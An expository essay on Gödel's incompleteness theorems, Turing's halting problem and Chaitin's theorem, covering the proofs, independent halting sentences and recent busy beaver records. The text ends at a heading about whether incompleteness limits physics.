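# Do Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the halting problem limit scientific knowledge?

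## What Gödel and Turing proved

In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published two theorems about what a fixed list of axioms can prove. Any such list that is consistent and covers the arithmetic of whole numbers can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical sentences, and it cannot prove its own consistency. Five years later the English mathematician Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. Mathematicians accept these results, but there is dispute over what they mean for science. On the barrier reading, they mark facts that science cannot know. For example, the physicist Claus Kiefer (2023) concludes in *Gödel's undecidability theorems and the search for a theory of everything* that physicists can never decide whether a given theory is the final one unless space-time is discrete. On the structuralist reading, a question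 that the axioms leave open shows only that they fit more than one mathematical structure, not that there is a hidden fact.

### Hilbert against "ignorabimus"

The claim that science has permanent limits is older than the theorems. In an 1872 lecture, the Berlin physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond borrowed Laplace's idea of a mind that knows the position and motion of every atom and computes the whole past and future from one formula. He argued that even this mind would not understand what matter and force are, or how moving atoms give rise to consciousness. Scientists were used to saying "ignoramus" (we do not know) in the hope of learning later, but for these questions he proposed "ignorabimus" (we shall not know). He thought everything else was open, in principle, to calculation. Laplace's mind could understand everything about a body in dreamless sleep except the nature of matter and force.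 Gödel and Turing found limits in proof and calculation, which du Bois-Reymond had treated as safe.

David Hilbert, the leading mathematician of the next generation, rejected the slogan. At the Paris congress of 1900 he declared that in mathematics there is no ignorabimus. He held that every definite problem must be settled exactly, either by an answer or by a proof that no solution is possible. By that standard, an impossibility proof such as Turing's settles its problem. On 8 September 1930, in Königsberg, Hilbert addressed the same scientific society that had heard du Bois-Reymond and extended the claim to natural science. He closed with the words "We must know, we will know." Smith points out in *David Hilbert's Radio Address* that Gödel had announced his first incompleteness theorem in the same city one day earlier, in a round-table discussion.

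From 1921 Hilbert pursued a programme with two parts, which Zach describes in *Kurt Gödel, ‘Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme’*. The first was to write all of mathematics as a system of axioms, and the second was to prove that no contradiction follows from them. Critics such as L. E. J. Brouwer had objected to reasoning that treats infinite collections as finished objects. Hilbert replied that a proof about infinity is still a finite string of signs, which can be studied by methods no critic doubts. He called these methods "finitary". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert’s Program*, their basic objects are rows of strokes such as 1, 11 and 111, which anyone can survey, compare and join together. A consistency proof would show how to rewrite any derivation, step by step, into a form that plainly could not end in a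 contradiction. In the version that *Hilbert’s Program and Infinity* (2026) describes, the rewriting turns derivations in the full system into derivations in its finitary part. By 1928 Hilbert believed that his collaborators had proved the theory of whole numbers consistent, and he asked for a proof that its axioms settle every question in their language.

### Axioms, proofs and structures

A formal system consists of a language, axioms and rules of inference, specified precisely enough that a machine can check whether a given text is a proof. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas in which each formula is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A system "proves" a sentence if some proof ends with that sentence, and "refutes" a sentence if it proves its negation.

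A small example is the arithmetic of Raphael Robinson, which logicians call Q. Its language has the sign 0, the sign S for "the successor of" (so S0 is one and SS0 is two), and signs for addition and multiplication. Besides the ordinary rules of logic it has seven axioms, which hold for all x and y:

1. Sx ≠ 0
2. If Sx = Sy, then x = y
3. If x ≠ 0, then x = Sz for some z
4. x + 0 = x
5. x + Sy = S(x + y)
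6. x · 0 = 0
7. x · Sy = (x · y) + x

Here is a proof in Q that one plus one is two. Axiom 5 gives S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0). Axiom 4 gives S0 + 0 = S0. Substituting the second equation into the first gives S0 + S0 = SS0. Checking each line requires no understanding of numbers, so a machine could do it.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is complete if, for every sentence of its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation. A sentence is independent of a system if the system proves neither the sentence nor its negation.

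The axioms of Q do not fix what the signs stand for. A structure for Q is any collection of objects, with operations on them, that makes the seven axioms true. The natural numbers 0, 1, 2, … are one such structure. Adding a single new object, ∞, to the natural numbers gives another if we define the operations suitably. Let ∞ be its own successor, and let every sum involving ∞ equal ∞. Let every product involving ∞ also equal ∞, except that a product with 0 is 0. All seven axioms still hold.

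The sentence "no number is its own successor" is true of the natural numbers and false in the structure with ∞. The rules of inference preserve truth, so whatever Q proves is true in both structures. Q therefore proves neither this sentence nor its negation. Logicians call the sentence universal because it is true exactly when every natural number passes a mechanical test, so one counterexample would refute it. Q proves each single case, 0 ≠ S0, S0 ≠ SS0 and so on, but not the generalisation.

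This gap comes from a missing axiom, the principle of induction, which states that if 0 has a property, and Sx has it whenever x does, then every number has it. Adding induction to Q for every property that the language can express gives Peano arithmetic, or PA, the standard system for whole numbers. PA has infinitely many axioms, but a machine can still recognise each of them. It proves in two lines that no number is its own successor. Leaving out an axiom can make any system incomplete, but Hilbert expected that a good enough list of axioms would leave no question open.

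### The two incompleteness theorems

Let F be a formal system. The theorems below are in modern form, with an improvement that the American logician J. Barkley Rosser made in 1936.

*First theorem.* If F is consistent and contains the arithmetic of Q, then some sentence in the language of F is independent of F.

*Second theorem.* If F is consistent and contains somewhat more arithmetic than Q, then F does not prove the sentence that expresses F's consistency.

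The extra arithmetic in the second theorem is a limited form of induction, enough for reasoning about strings of symbols.

Each condition is necessary. Without the requirement that a machine can recognise the axioms, one could take every true arithmetical sentence as an axiom. The resulting system would be consistent and complete, but nobody could use it to check a proof. The system must contain enough arithmetic because some weaker theories, such as elementary Euclidean geometry, are complete. It must also be consistent because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, which makes it complete but useless.

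The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a system meets the arithmetic requirement if one can translate Q into it, even if the system is not about arithmetic. ZFC, the usual axioms for sets and hence for mathematics as a whole, meets the requirement because mathematicians can define the numbers as particular sets.

Adding axioms does not remove the incompleteness. If G is independent of F, one can add G as an axiom, and the new system proves G in one line. But the new system is also a formal system with enough arithmetic, so if it is consistent, it has an independent sentence of its own. This recurrence distinguishes the theorem from the gap in Q. Since the new system proves G, the theorem shows only that G is unprovable in F, not that it is unprovable in any absolute sense.

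In a footnote to *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems*, Gödel remarks that his independent sentences always become decidable once one adds suitable higher types, that is, variables for sets of a higher level than the system had before. The logician Rachael Alvir, interviewed by Wolchover in *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, relies on that footnote when she denies that the theorems show mathematics to be limited. The footnote supports her for the sentences Gödel constructed, but it does not show that every arithmetical question can be answered in some acceptable system. Alvir herself holds that the mathematical results alone cannot settle whether this is so.

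### How the first proof works

The proof begins by replacing texts with numbers. Gödel worked in a version of *Principia Mathematica*, the system of Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, and gave each basic sign an odd number: 1 for 0, 3 for S, 5 for "not", and so on. To code a string, he raised the primes 2, 3, 5, … in order to the numbers of its signs and multiplied the results. The string S0 becomes 2³ × 3¹ = 24, and SS0 becomes 2³ × 3³ × 5¹ = 1080. Factoring the number recovers the string, so no two strings share a code. He coded proofs, which are sequences of formulas, in a similar way. The details of the coding do not matter as long as a machine can convert text to numbers and back.

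Facts about formulas now correspond to facts about numbers. Zach counts 46 functions and relations that Gödel built up step by step, from simple arithmetic to the rules of inference. The 45th is the relation "x codes a proof of the formula with code y". A machine can determine whether this relation holds for any two numbers by decoding them and checking the lines. Gödel then argued that the system F can reproduce every such check. There is a formula Proof(x, y) such that F proves Proof(m, n) if m codes a proof of the formula with code n, and refutes it otherwise.

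The 46th definition is provability, written Prov(y) and defined as "some x codes a proof of y". It behaves differently from the other 45. If a formula has a proof, a search through 0, 1, 2, … will reach the proof's code, and F can confirm that it codes a proof of the formula. If the formula has no proof, the search never ends, and F may be unable to prove that it never ends.

The next step produces the independent sentence. The construction here follows the outline that Gödel gave at the start of his paper.

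1. Make a numbered list of all formulas with one free variable, such as "x is even" or "x is prime".
2. For any number n, take the nth formula on the list and put n itself in place of the variable. The result is a sentence, which F may or may not prove.
3. "The nth formula, with n put in, has no proof in F" therefore describes a property of the number n. Thanks to the coding, a formula of arithmetic with one free variable expresses that property.
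4. This formula is itself on the list. Call its place q.
5. Put q into it, and call the resulting sentence G.

By construction, G is true exactly when the qth formula, with q put in, has no proof in F. But the qth formula with q put in is G. Writing ⌜G⌝ for the code of G, F itself can prove the equivalence

G ↔ not Prov(⌜G⌝).

Popular accounts describe G as a sentence that states its own unprovability, and Gödel used similar words. He added that this is not circular, because G concerns a definite formula found by a definite computation, and that formula turns out to be G only afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more cautious, because the equivalence between G and the statement that G is unprovable guarantees only that they have the same truth value, not the same meaning. The argument needs only this equivalence.

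Suppose first that F proves G. Then some number codes that proof, and F proves that it does, so F proves Prov(⌜G⌝). By the equivalence, F also proves "not G", so F is inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G.

Suppose next that F proves "not G". By the equivalence, F also proves Prov(⌜G⌝), that is, "some number codes a proof of G". If F is consistent, however, G has no proof in F, so F also proves that 0 does not code a proof of G, that 1 does not, and so on for every number. F would then prove that a number with a certain property exists while also proving, for each particular number, that it lacks the property. Consistency alone does not rule this out, because no single proof in F contains all of the infinitely many refutations. Gödel therefore had to assume as well that F never does this, a condition he named ω-consistency.

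Rosser removed the extra assumption by replacing G with a sentence R that is equivalent in F to "for every proof of R there is a proof of 'not R' with a smaller code". Suppose that F is consistent and proves R, and let m code the proof. Then there is no proof of "not R", and F can verify that none of the finitely many numbers below m codes one. So F proves that m is a counterexample to R, and hence proves "not R", which contradicts its consistency. Suppose instead that F is consistent and proves "not R", with a proof coded by k. Then there is no proof of R, and F can verify that no number up to k codes one. So F proves that any proof of R would have a code larger than k, and therefore larger than the code of a proof of "not R". Hence F proves R, which again contradicts its consistency. Consistency alone is enough because each case requires checking only finitely many numbers.

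G is equivalent to a universal arithmetical sentence, like "no number is its own successor", and F proves each individual case of it. If F is consistent, then no number codes a proof of G, which is all that G requires to be true. Writers often call G "true but unprovable" for this reason, but anyone who doubts that F is consistent has the same reason to doubt G.

### Why consistency escapes proof

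The first half of the argument just given has the form "if F is consistent, then F does not prove G". It is elementary reasoning about strings of symbols, and through the coding F can carry it out. The sentence Con(F), "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1", expresses the consistency of F. So F proves

Con(F) → G.

If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G in one more step. But by the first theorem, a consistent F does not prove G, so it does not prove Con(F) either.

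Gödel only sketched this proof. Hilbert and his collaborator Paul Bernays published the first complete version in 1939, for a single system. The difficulty is in specifying what counts as a sentence that "expresses" F's consistency. If we write the sentence using Rosser's altered notion of proof, F proves it, even though the altered notion applies to exactly the same sentences as the ordinary one if F is consistent. The second theorem therefore needs conditions on how the formula for provability works inside F, beyond the requirement that it pick out the right sentences.

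A system's inability to prove its own consistency matters little by itself, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its consistency. It damaged Hilbert's programme because he wanted to use weak, finitary methods to prove that strong systems are consistent. If all finitary reasoning fits inside the system of *Principia*, then any finitary proof of that system's consistency would also fit inside it, and the second theorem rules out such a proof. John von Neumann, who had heard Gödel speak in Königsberg, worked out the second theorem independently within weeks, and he and Bernays soon accepted the consequence for the programme. Gödel was more reserved in his paper. He wrote that the result does not contradict Hilbert's standpoint, because there might be finitary proofs that the system cannot express.

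Most logicians have since sided with von Neumann and Bernays, but the consistency of arithmetic can still be proved. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that PA is consistent by induction along an ordering much longer than that of the natural numbers, up to a point written as ε₀. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that PA cannot formalise this method, as Gödel's theorem requires. How much assurance the proof gives depends on whether one finds the longer induction as evident as the axioms it supports.

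### Turing's machines and the halting problem

Gödel's first theorem relies on the idea of a mechanical check, and in 1931 nobody had a satisfactory general definition of "mechanical". In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) supplied one by asking what a person does when computing with pencil and paper. His machine has a tape divided into squares, each blank or bearing one symbol. It scans one square at a time and is always in one of finitely many internal conditions. The condition and the scanned symbol together determine whether the machine writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square to the left or right, and which condition it enters next. A finite table lists these rules. Turing's first example has four conditions and writes 010101… for ever, moving two squares to the right after each symbol.

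The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that every computation a person can carry out by rule can also be carried out by some Turing machine. The American logician Alonzo Church reached an equivalent definition in the same year as Turing by another route. The claim is a thesis and not a theorem because "what a person can carry out by rule" is an informal notion, but *Undecidability in Physics* (Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues, 2025) reports that most mathematicians and computer scientists accept it. The thesis also gave logicians an exact account of "mechanical", which let them state Gödel's theorem for every formal system and not only for *Principia* and related systems.

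Since a machine's table is a finite text, Turing could code it as a whole number, much as Gödel had coded formulas. One machine can therefore take another's description as input. Turing described a universal machine that reads the table of any machine and imitates it, which is essentially what a programmable computer does. He then turned to a problem that no machine can solve, that of determining whether a given machine prints digits forever ("circle-free") or only finitely many ("circular"). Textbooks now use a simpler variant, the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input.

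The proof supposes that an algorithm for the halting problem exists and derives a contradiction.

1. Suppose that there is a program H which takes any program p and any input x, always finishes, and outputs "yes" if p stops on x and "no" if p runs for ever.
2. Use H to write a new program D. Given the text of a program p, D runs H to find out whether p stops when its input is its own text. If H outputs "yes", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "no", D stops.
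3. Run D on its own text.
4. If D stops, then H must have output "no", which was the wrong answer. If D runs for ever, then H must have output "yes", which was also wrong.

So no such H exists, no matter how much time or memory it is allowed. The proof is also constructive, so for any program proposed as H, we can write down a specific case on which it fails. Logicians call the halting problem undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm correctly answers every question in this infinite family.

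The halting problem is asymmetric in the same way as provability. Anyone who runs a program that stops will eventually see it stop, but running a program that never stops cannot show that it never will. That requires a separate proof, and for some explicit machines the axioms of ZFC are not enough to give one.

Turing was addressing Hilbert's 1928 "Entscheidungsproblem", or decision problem, which was to find an algorithm that decides whether a given statement is provable from given axioms. He and Church both showed that no such algorithm exists. Hilbert had also hoped that the axioms of mathematics were complete and that finitary methods could prove them consistent. By the end of 1936, the hopes for completeness and a decision procedure had failed, and most logicians thought that the hope for a finitary consistency proof had failed too.

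### Completeness and incompleteness

Gödel also proved a completeness theorem, which is compatible with the first incompleteness theorem despite its name. It states that in first-order logic, if a sentence is true in every structure that satisfies the axioms, then the axioms prove it. First-order logic uses "and", "not", "for all" and "there is", and its "for all" ranges over the objects of a structure, not over sets of those objects. Q, PA and ZFC all use this logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* identifies the completeness theorem as the main result of his 1929 dissertation. He presented it in Königsberg on 6 September 1930, the day before he announced incompleteness.

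The word "complete" has different meanings in Gödel's completeness and incompleteness theorems. In 1929 Gödel showed that the rules of logic are complete, meaning that they can derive everything that follows from a given set of axioms. In 1931 he showed that the axioms of arithmetic are incomplete, meaning that some sentences of arithmetic can be neither proved nor disproved from them. Because the rules of logic are already complete, better rules of inference would not settle these sentences.

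If a sentence A is independent of F, then A is true in some structures that satisfy F and false in others, just as "no number is its own successor" is true in the natural numbers and false in the structure with ∞. This follows from the completeness theorem. If A were true in every structure that satisfies F, then F would prove A. Since F does not prove A, A is false in at least one such structure. The same reasoning applied to "not A" shows that A is true in at least one.

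PA's Gödel sentence G is true in the familiar structure of numbers 0, 1, 2, and so on. A structure that satisfies PA but makes G false must contain an object c that satisfies the formula "c codes a proof of G". Yet PA proves of each of the numbers 0, S0, SS0, … that it codes no such proof, so c is none of these. It is larger than all of them, and counting up from 0 never reaches it. Logicians call such objects non-standard numbers. Induction, which ruled out ∞, does not rule them out. Nor does c code an actual proof of G, because every actual proof is a finite text whose code is an ordinary number.

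Supporters of both readings can accept that almost everyone takes 0, 1, 2, … to be the intended structure of arithmetic and regards the other structures that satisfy the axioms as by-products. G therefore counts as simply true if PA is consistent, even though PA does not prove it. The theorems of 1929, 1931 and 1936 do not settle whether every system of axioms has one intended structure in this way.

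## Independent sentences and undecidable problems

### Two meanings of "undecidable"

Logicians use "undecidable" for both Gödel's and Turing's findings. The "formally undecidable propositions" in Gödel's title are single sentences that a particular system neither proves nor refutes. Turing's undecidable problem is an infinite family of questions that no single algorithm answers correctly in every case. Turing called his conclusions "superficially similar" to Gödel's. To distinguish the two senses, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues reserve "undecidable" for problems and call Gödel's sentences "axiomatically independent".

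A sentence is independent only relative to a system. For example, Q can neither prove nor refute that some number is its own successor, but PA proves that none is. The undecidability of the halting problem does not depend on a choice of axioms, because Turing proved that no algorithm can solve it.

A single yes-or-no question is never an undecidable problem. An example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. One program prints "yes" and stops, and another prints "no" and stops. If the question has an answer, one of these programs gives it, so a correct algorithm exists even if nobody knows which one it is. The same is true of any finite list of yes-or-no questions. Ten questions have 1,024 possible lists of answers, and a program that prints the right list solves the problem. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues conclude that an undecidable problem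 must involve infinity somewhere, as infinitely many instances, infinitely many particles or infinite precision. Whether one given program halts can therefore be "undecidable" only in Gödel's sense, relative to a specified formal system.

A sentence can also be independent without involving an undecidable problem. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues describe Euclid's parallel postulate as the first known case of independence, since the other axioms of plane geometry neither prove nor refute it. But elementary Euclidean geometry, which includes the postulate, is complete, and any complete and consistent formal system is decidable, because a machine can list all its proofs until one ends with a given sentence or its negation.

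Mathematicians have found many undecidable problems besides Turing's. Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1953 that, roughly speaking, no algorithm can work out from the text of an arbitrary program what the program does, or even whether it prints "Hello World". Around 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, proved that no algorithm can tell in every case whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. His proof relies on translating every program into an equation that has a solution exactly if the program halts, so an algorithm for the equations would also solve the halting problem. Physicists have since used similar translations to find undecidable questions about physical models.

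### Incompleteness from the halting problem

Turing's theorem gives a second proof of incompleteness, which needs no Gödel sentence. Let F be a formal system that contains the arithmetic of Q and can express "p halts" for every program p. (We can ignore inputs because a program can begin by writing its own.) Suppose that F is sound, so it proves no false sentence about halting, and that it proves or refutes every sentence about halting. Then the following procedure would solve the halting problem.

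1. Given a program p, generate all texts in order of length and check whether each one is a proof in F.
2. Stop on reaching a proof of "p halts" or a proof of "p never halts".
3. Give the answer that the proof supports.

Suppose a sound formal system F, whose proofs a computer can list, could prove or refute every sentence of the form "program P halts". We could then find out whether any program halts by searching F's proofs. The search would always end because F settles every such sentence, and the answer would be right because F is sound. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program, so F must leave some halting sentence unsettled. This argument assumes soundness, which is stronger than consistency, but Perales-Eceiza and colleagues point out that Rosser's method can reduce the assumption to consistency.

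If p halts, a step-by-step record of its run can be turned into a proof in F that it halts. So if F can neither prove nor disprove that a program halts, that program runs for ever.

There must be infinitely many of these programs. If there were only fifty, a procedure could use a table that lists those fifty as never halting and search for proofs in all other cases. It would then decide halting for every program, but Turing proved that no such procedure exists. His proof also covers procedures that nobody knows how to write, so the argument holds even if nobody can identify the fifty programs.

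Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, following the mathematician Bjorn Poonen, give an argument that applies to every undecidable problem. If a machine can translate each of the problem's questions into a sentence of F, and F proves no wrong answers, then infinitely many of those questions have answers that are independent of F.

The questions this result leaves unsettled depend on the system, and the argument does not produce a question that every system leaves open. If p never halts, one can add "p never halts" to F as an axiom, as with Gödel's G, and the new system is still sound. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues write that many instances of undecidable problems in physics cannot be proved or disproved "from the axioms of mathematics (whatever they are)". This is correct for any list of axioms fixed in advance, but which instances remain open depends on the list. Turing's theorem does not address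 whether anyone would have good grounds for accepting the extra axiom.

The counting argument also does not identify any particular unsettled program. *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers*, written for bbchallenge, an online collaboration that studies small Turing machines, describes how to build one. Let M be a program that lists the theorems of a system T and stops if it finds the theorem "M does not stop". (A program can work with its own text, by a construction much like Gödel's.) If M stopped, T would have proved a false statement. So if T is sound, M runs forever, and T does not prove that it does.

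### Universal arithmetical sentences

"Program p never halts" is a universal arithmetical sentence because it is true exactly when every number t passes the test "p has not halted after t steps". Goldbach's conjecture is another, where the test is whether a given even number is the sum of two primes. The consistency of a system is a third, and a number passes its test if it does not code a proof of 0 = 1.

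Every universal sentence also corresponds to a program that tests 0, 1, 2 and so on and halts at the first failure. The sentence is true if and only if that program runs for ever. For Goldbach's conjecture the program can be very small. Using Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, Leng (2024) verified that a Turing machine with 27 states halts exactly if the conjecture is false, and then cut the machine to 25 states. (A "state" here is one of Turing's internal conditions, so the number of states measures the length of the program.)

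The correspondence is harder to see for some conjectures, such as the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of primes. The hypothesis is equivalent to a claim about a mechanical test of whole numbers. In *Three announcements*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that he, Matiyasevich and Stefan O'Rear had built a 744-state machine that halts exactly if the hypothesis is false.

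If a universal sentence is independent of even a modest system such as Q, then it is true, which matters for any claim about hidden facts. Suppose that A is universal and false. Then some number n fails the test. Testing n is a finite computation, and Q can prove the result of any finite computation, so Q refutes A. Therefore, if Q does not refute A, then A is true. The same reasoning applies to PA, ZFC and every other system that contains the arithmetic of Q.

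A proof that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of PA would therefore also show that the conjecture is true. Such a proof would have to show that PA does not refute the conjecture, which implies that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The proof would need assumptions that go beyond PA, because otherwise the same steps could be carried out in PA, and the conjecture would be provable there rather than independent.

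The argument does not carry over to arithmetical sentences of other forms. If the sentence "there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2" were false, there would be a last pair, but no finite computation on that pair could show that no other follows, so independence would leave the truth of the sentence open. In a comment under his 2016 blog post *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson noted that the natural examples he knew of arithmetical sentences independent of PA had this more complicated form. One is Goodstein's theorem, which states that certain sequences of whole numbers always come back down to zero after growing enormously.

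### A machine that searches ZFC for a contradiction

The best-known explicit example of an independent halting sentence comes from the second incompleteness theorem. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) describes a machine Z that lists the theorems of ZFC by applying the rules of inference to the axioms in every possible way, and halts if it reaches 0 = 1. Z runs forever if and only if ZFC is consistent. If ZFC proved that Z never halts, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out if ZFC is consistent.

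For full independence, ZFC must also fail to prove that Z halts. This requires slightly more than consistency, although Yedidia and Aaronson treat it as a consequence of consistency. A consistent system could prove "Z halts" even if Z never does, and Gödel had to assume ω-consistency in 1931 to rule out the same kind of false proof. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues make the stronger assumption that ZFC proves no false arithmetical sentences. "Z halts" is true in some structures that satisfy the axioms, but only because the halting step there is a non-standard number.

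The example of Z gives little support to the idea that independence hides the answer to a question. If Z halted, the record of its run would prove that it halts, and the result would be a disaster for mathematics. If Z does not halt, ZFC is consistent, as everyone who relies on ZFC already assumes. Most mathematicians therefore have an opinion about what Z does, based on the same grounds that lead them to trust ZFC, although they have no proof from ZFC alone.

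Yedidia and Aaronson wanted to know how short a program with this property can be. Aaronson estimated that, with the tools they had, a machine that searched directly for contradictions would need millions of states. They instead used a statement about certain infinite graphs, found by the logician Harvey Friedman, that is false if ZFC is inconsistent. A program can look for counterexamples to this statement without handling the axioms of set theory. The resulting machine has 7,910 states, uses two symbols and starts on a blank tape.

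The shortcut weakened the result in one respect, because Friedman's statement is equivalent to the consistency of a theory stronger than ZFC. One must therefore trust the stronger theory to conclude that the machine runs for ever. If the machine halted, this would show that the stronger theory is inconsistent, but not that ZFC is. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, Friedman's result also has no published proof.

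Within weeks, O'Rear removed this dependence by writing a machine that searches for contradictions in set theory directly. It needed only 1,919 states, which he later reduced to 748. The axiom of choice makes no difference, since set theory with and without it proves the same arithmetical sentences. By August 2025 Andrew J. Wade had reached 432 states. Four more records followed within eleven days in October 2026. Elliot Glazer, working with ChatGPT, reached 230 on 19 October, and Vladimir Reshetnikov reached the current record of 215 two days later. Reshetnikov used Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, to write a proof of the machine's correctness that the proof checker Rocq can verify.

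Some of the recent savings come from changing the theory that the machine searches. The machine can search any theory that is consistent exactly when ZFC is, and a theory with shorter axioms takes fewer states to write down. The mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026) observed that the theory behind the 230-state machine is surprisingly small and seems to have just one axiom scheme, a pattern that generates all the axioms.

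### Busy beaver numbers

These machines put an upper limit on the values of n for which ZFC can determine the busy beaver number BB(n). The number comes from a game that the mathematician Tibor Radó invented in 1962. The player chooses a number n and looks for the n-state machine that, starting on a blank tape, runs longest before halting. Machines that never halt do not count. BB(n) is the number of steps that the longest-running machine takes (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

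For each n there are finitely many n-state machines, so BB(n) is a definite whole number. But no algorithm computes BB(n) for every n, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. Anyone who knew BB(n) could decide whether an n-state machine halts by running it for BB(n) steps, since a machine still running after that will never stop. In the same way, knowing BB(25) would be enough to settle Goldbach's conjecture for someone who could run Leng's machine for that long.

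| States | Busy beaver number | What ZFC can prove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | the value |
| 2 | 6 | the value |
| 3 | 21 | the value |
| 4 | 107 | the value |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | the value |
| 6 to 214 | unknown | unknown |
| 215 or more | unknown | not the value, if ZFC is consistent |

The last row follows from the 215-state machine. Suppose ZFC proved that BB(215) = b for some number b. ZFC could also prove that the machine has not halted after b steps, since that is a finite computation. ZFC would then prove that the machine never halts, and so prove its own consistency. Adding unused states to the machine extends the argument to every larger number of states. ZFC therefore proves only finitely many busy beaver values, even though every busy beaver value is a definite number.

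The five-state Busy Beaver value shows how much harder it is to prove that machines run forever than that they halt. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, which a computer can confirm by running it. Showing that no other five-state machine halts later required a proof that each remaining candidate never halts, and that took until 2024. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, the bbchallenge Collaboration, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) report that they enumerated 181,385,789 machines and verified the result with the proof checker Coq, since renamed Rocq. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet used Claude in July 2026 to translate the proof into Lean for all but two difficult machines, and the translation covered those by the end of the month.

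Rocq is in principle stronger than set theory, but BusyBeaverWiki adds that set theory could reproduce everything the five-state proof uses. So ZFC settles the halting question for every machine with at most five states. This finite part of the halting problem was always decidable in Turing's sense, but before 2024 nobody knew which algorithm was correct. Now anyone can decide whether such a machine halts by running it for 47,176,870 steps and checking whether it has stopped.

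The six-state case remains unsolved. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a contributor known as mxdys found a six-state machine in June 2025 that halts only after more than 10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8)) steps, where 10↑↑k is a power tower of k tens, so that 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power 10¹⁰. On 30 October 2026, mxdys's list still had 608 machines that nobody had shown to halt or to run for ever, counting equivalent machines once.

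One of them is Antihydra, which researchers singled out in June 2024. In effect it starts with the number 8 and keeps multiplying by 3/2, rounding down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. It halts if the odd numbers in the sequence ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they would in a random sequence, the machine gets further and further from halting. BusyBeaverWiki's contributors therefore expect it to run for ever, but they have no proof. The question resembles the Collatz problem, a notoriously difficult problem about a sequence in which even numbers are halved and odd ones are tripled and increased by 1.

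Nobody has shown that Antihydra's behaviour is independent of ZFC, or even of PA. The lack of a proof is only weak evidence that none exists, since the four-state value also once looked hard. The first busy beaver number that ZFC cannot determine is known to lie somewhere from BB(6) to BB(215). In a 2020 survey, Aaronson conjectured that ZFC cannot determine BB(20) and that PA cannot determine BB(10). If he is right, independence affects some programs short enough to write on a napkin, not only programs designed to search for contradictions.

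### Chaitin's theorem

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin found many more independent sentences by measuring information. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. Most strings have no pattern that a short program could use. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits, so for every length at least one string has no program shorter than itself.

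By Chaitin's theorem, for every consistent formal system F with enough arithmetic there is a number L such that F proves no sentence of the form "the complexity of s is greater than L", where s is a particular string. Yet the sentence is true for all but finitely many strings, because only finitely many programs have L bits or fewer.

The proof uses a program that lists the proofs in F until it finds one whose conclusion is "the complexity of s is greater than L" for some s, and then prints that s. Most of the program is the same whatever L is. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits, then for L = 11,000 the program needs about 14 more bits to write down L, or about 10,014 in all. Suppose that F proves a sentence of this form for L = 11,000. The program finds such a proof and prints s, so s has a program of about 10,014 bits, and its complexity is not greater than 11,000. F can prove each step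 of the program's run, so it also proves that the complexity of s is not greater than 11,000, and is therefore inconsistent.

The threshold is needed because, for small values of c, a system can prove "the complexity of s is greater than c" for infinitely many strings. It does this by identifying the few strings that very short programs print and excluding them. A related result concerns programs that Chaitin calls "elegant", meaning that no shorter program has the same output. Infinitely many programs are elegant, but F can prove this of only finitely many, because a proof that a program longer than L bits is elegant would also prove that its output has complexity greater than L.

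Chaitin's theorem limits only proofs that something has high complexity, but popular accounts claim more for it. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues summarise it informally as the principle that a small amount of information in the axioms cannot prove things that contain more information. Taken literally, that is false, because a complicated sentence about something other than complexity may have a short proof. For example, if s is a patternless string of a billion bits, the sentence "s = s" contains far more information than the axioms of Q, yet it follows from the rules of logic in one step.

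According to the summary of Chaitin's *Scientific American* essay *The Limits of Reason*, his ideas imply that mathematics as a whole can never have a "theory of everything". Gödel's theorem already implies that no single formal system settles every question. Chaitin showed how common the unsettled questions are, since for any given system nearly every long string gives rise to one.

These exceptions are also easy to find. "The complexity of s is greater than L" is a universal arithmetical sentence, because a single program of L bits or fewer that prints s would refute it. If someone tosses a fair coin L + 100 times and writes down the result as a string s, the chance that a program of L bits or fewer prints s is below 1 in 2⁹⁹, because there are fewer than 2^(L+1) such programs and 2^(L+100) equally likely results. That person can therefore be almost certain that the complexity of s is greater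 than L. F can prove that nearly all strings of this length have complexity greater than L, but it cannot prove this about s.

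## The argument that incompleteness limits physics

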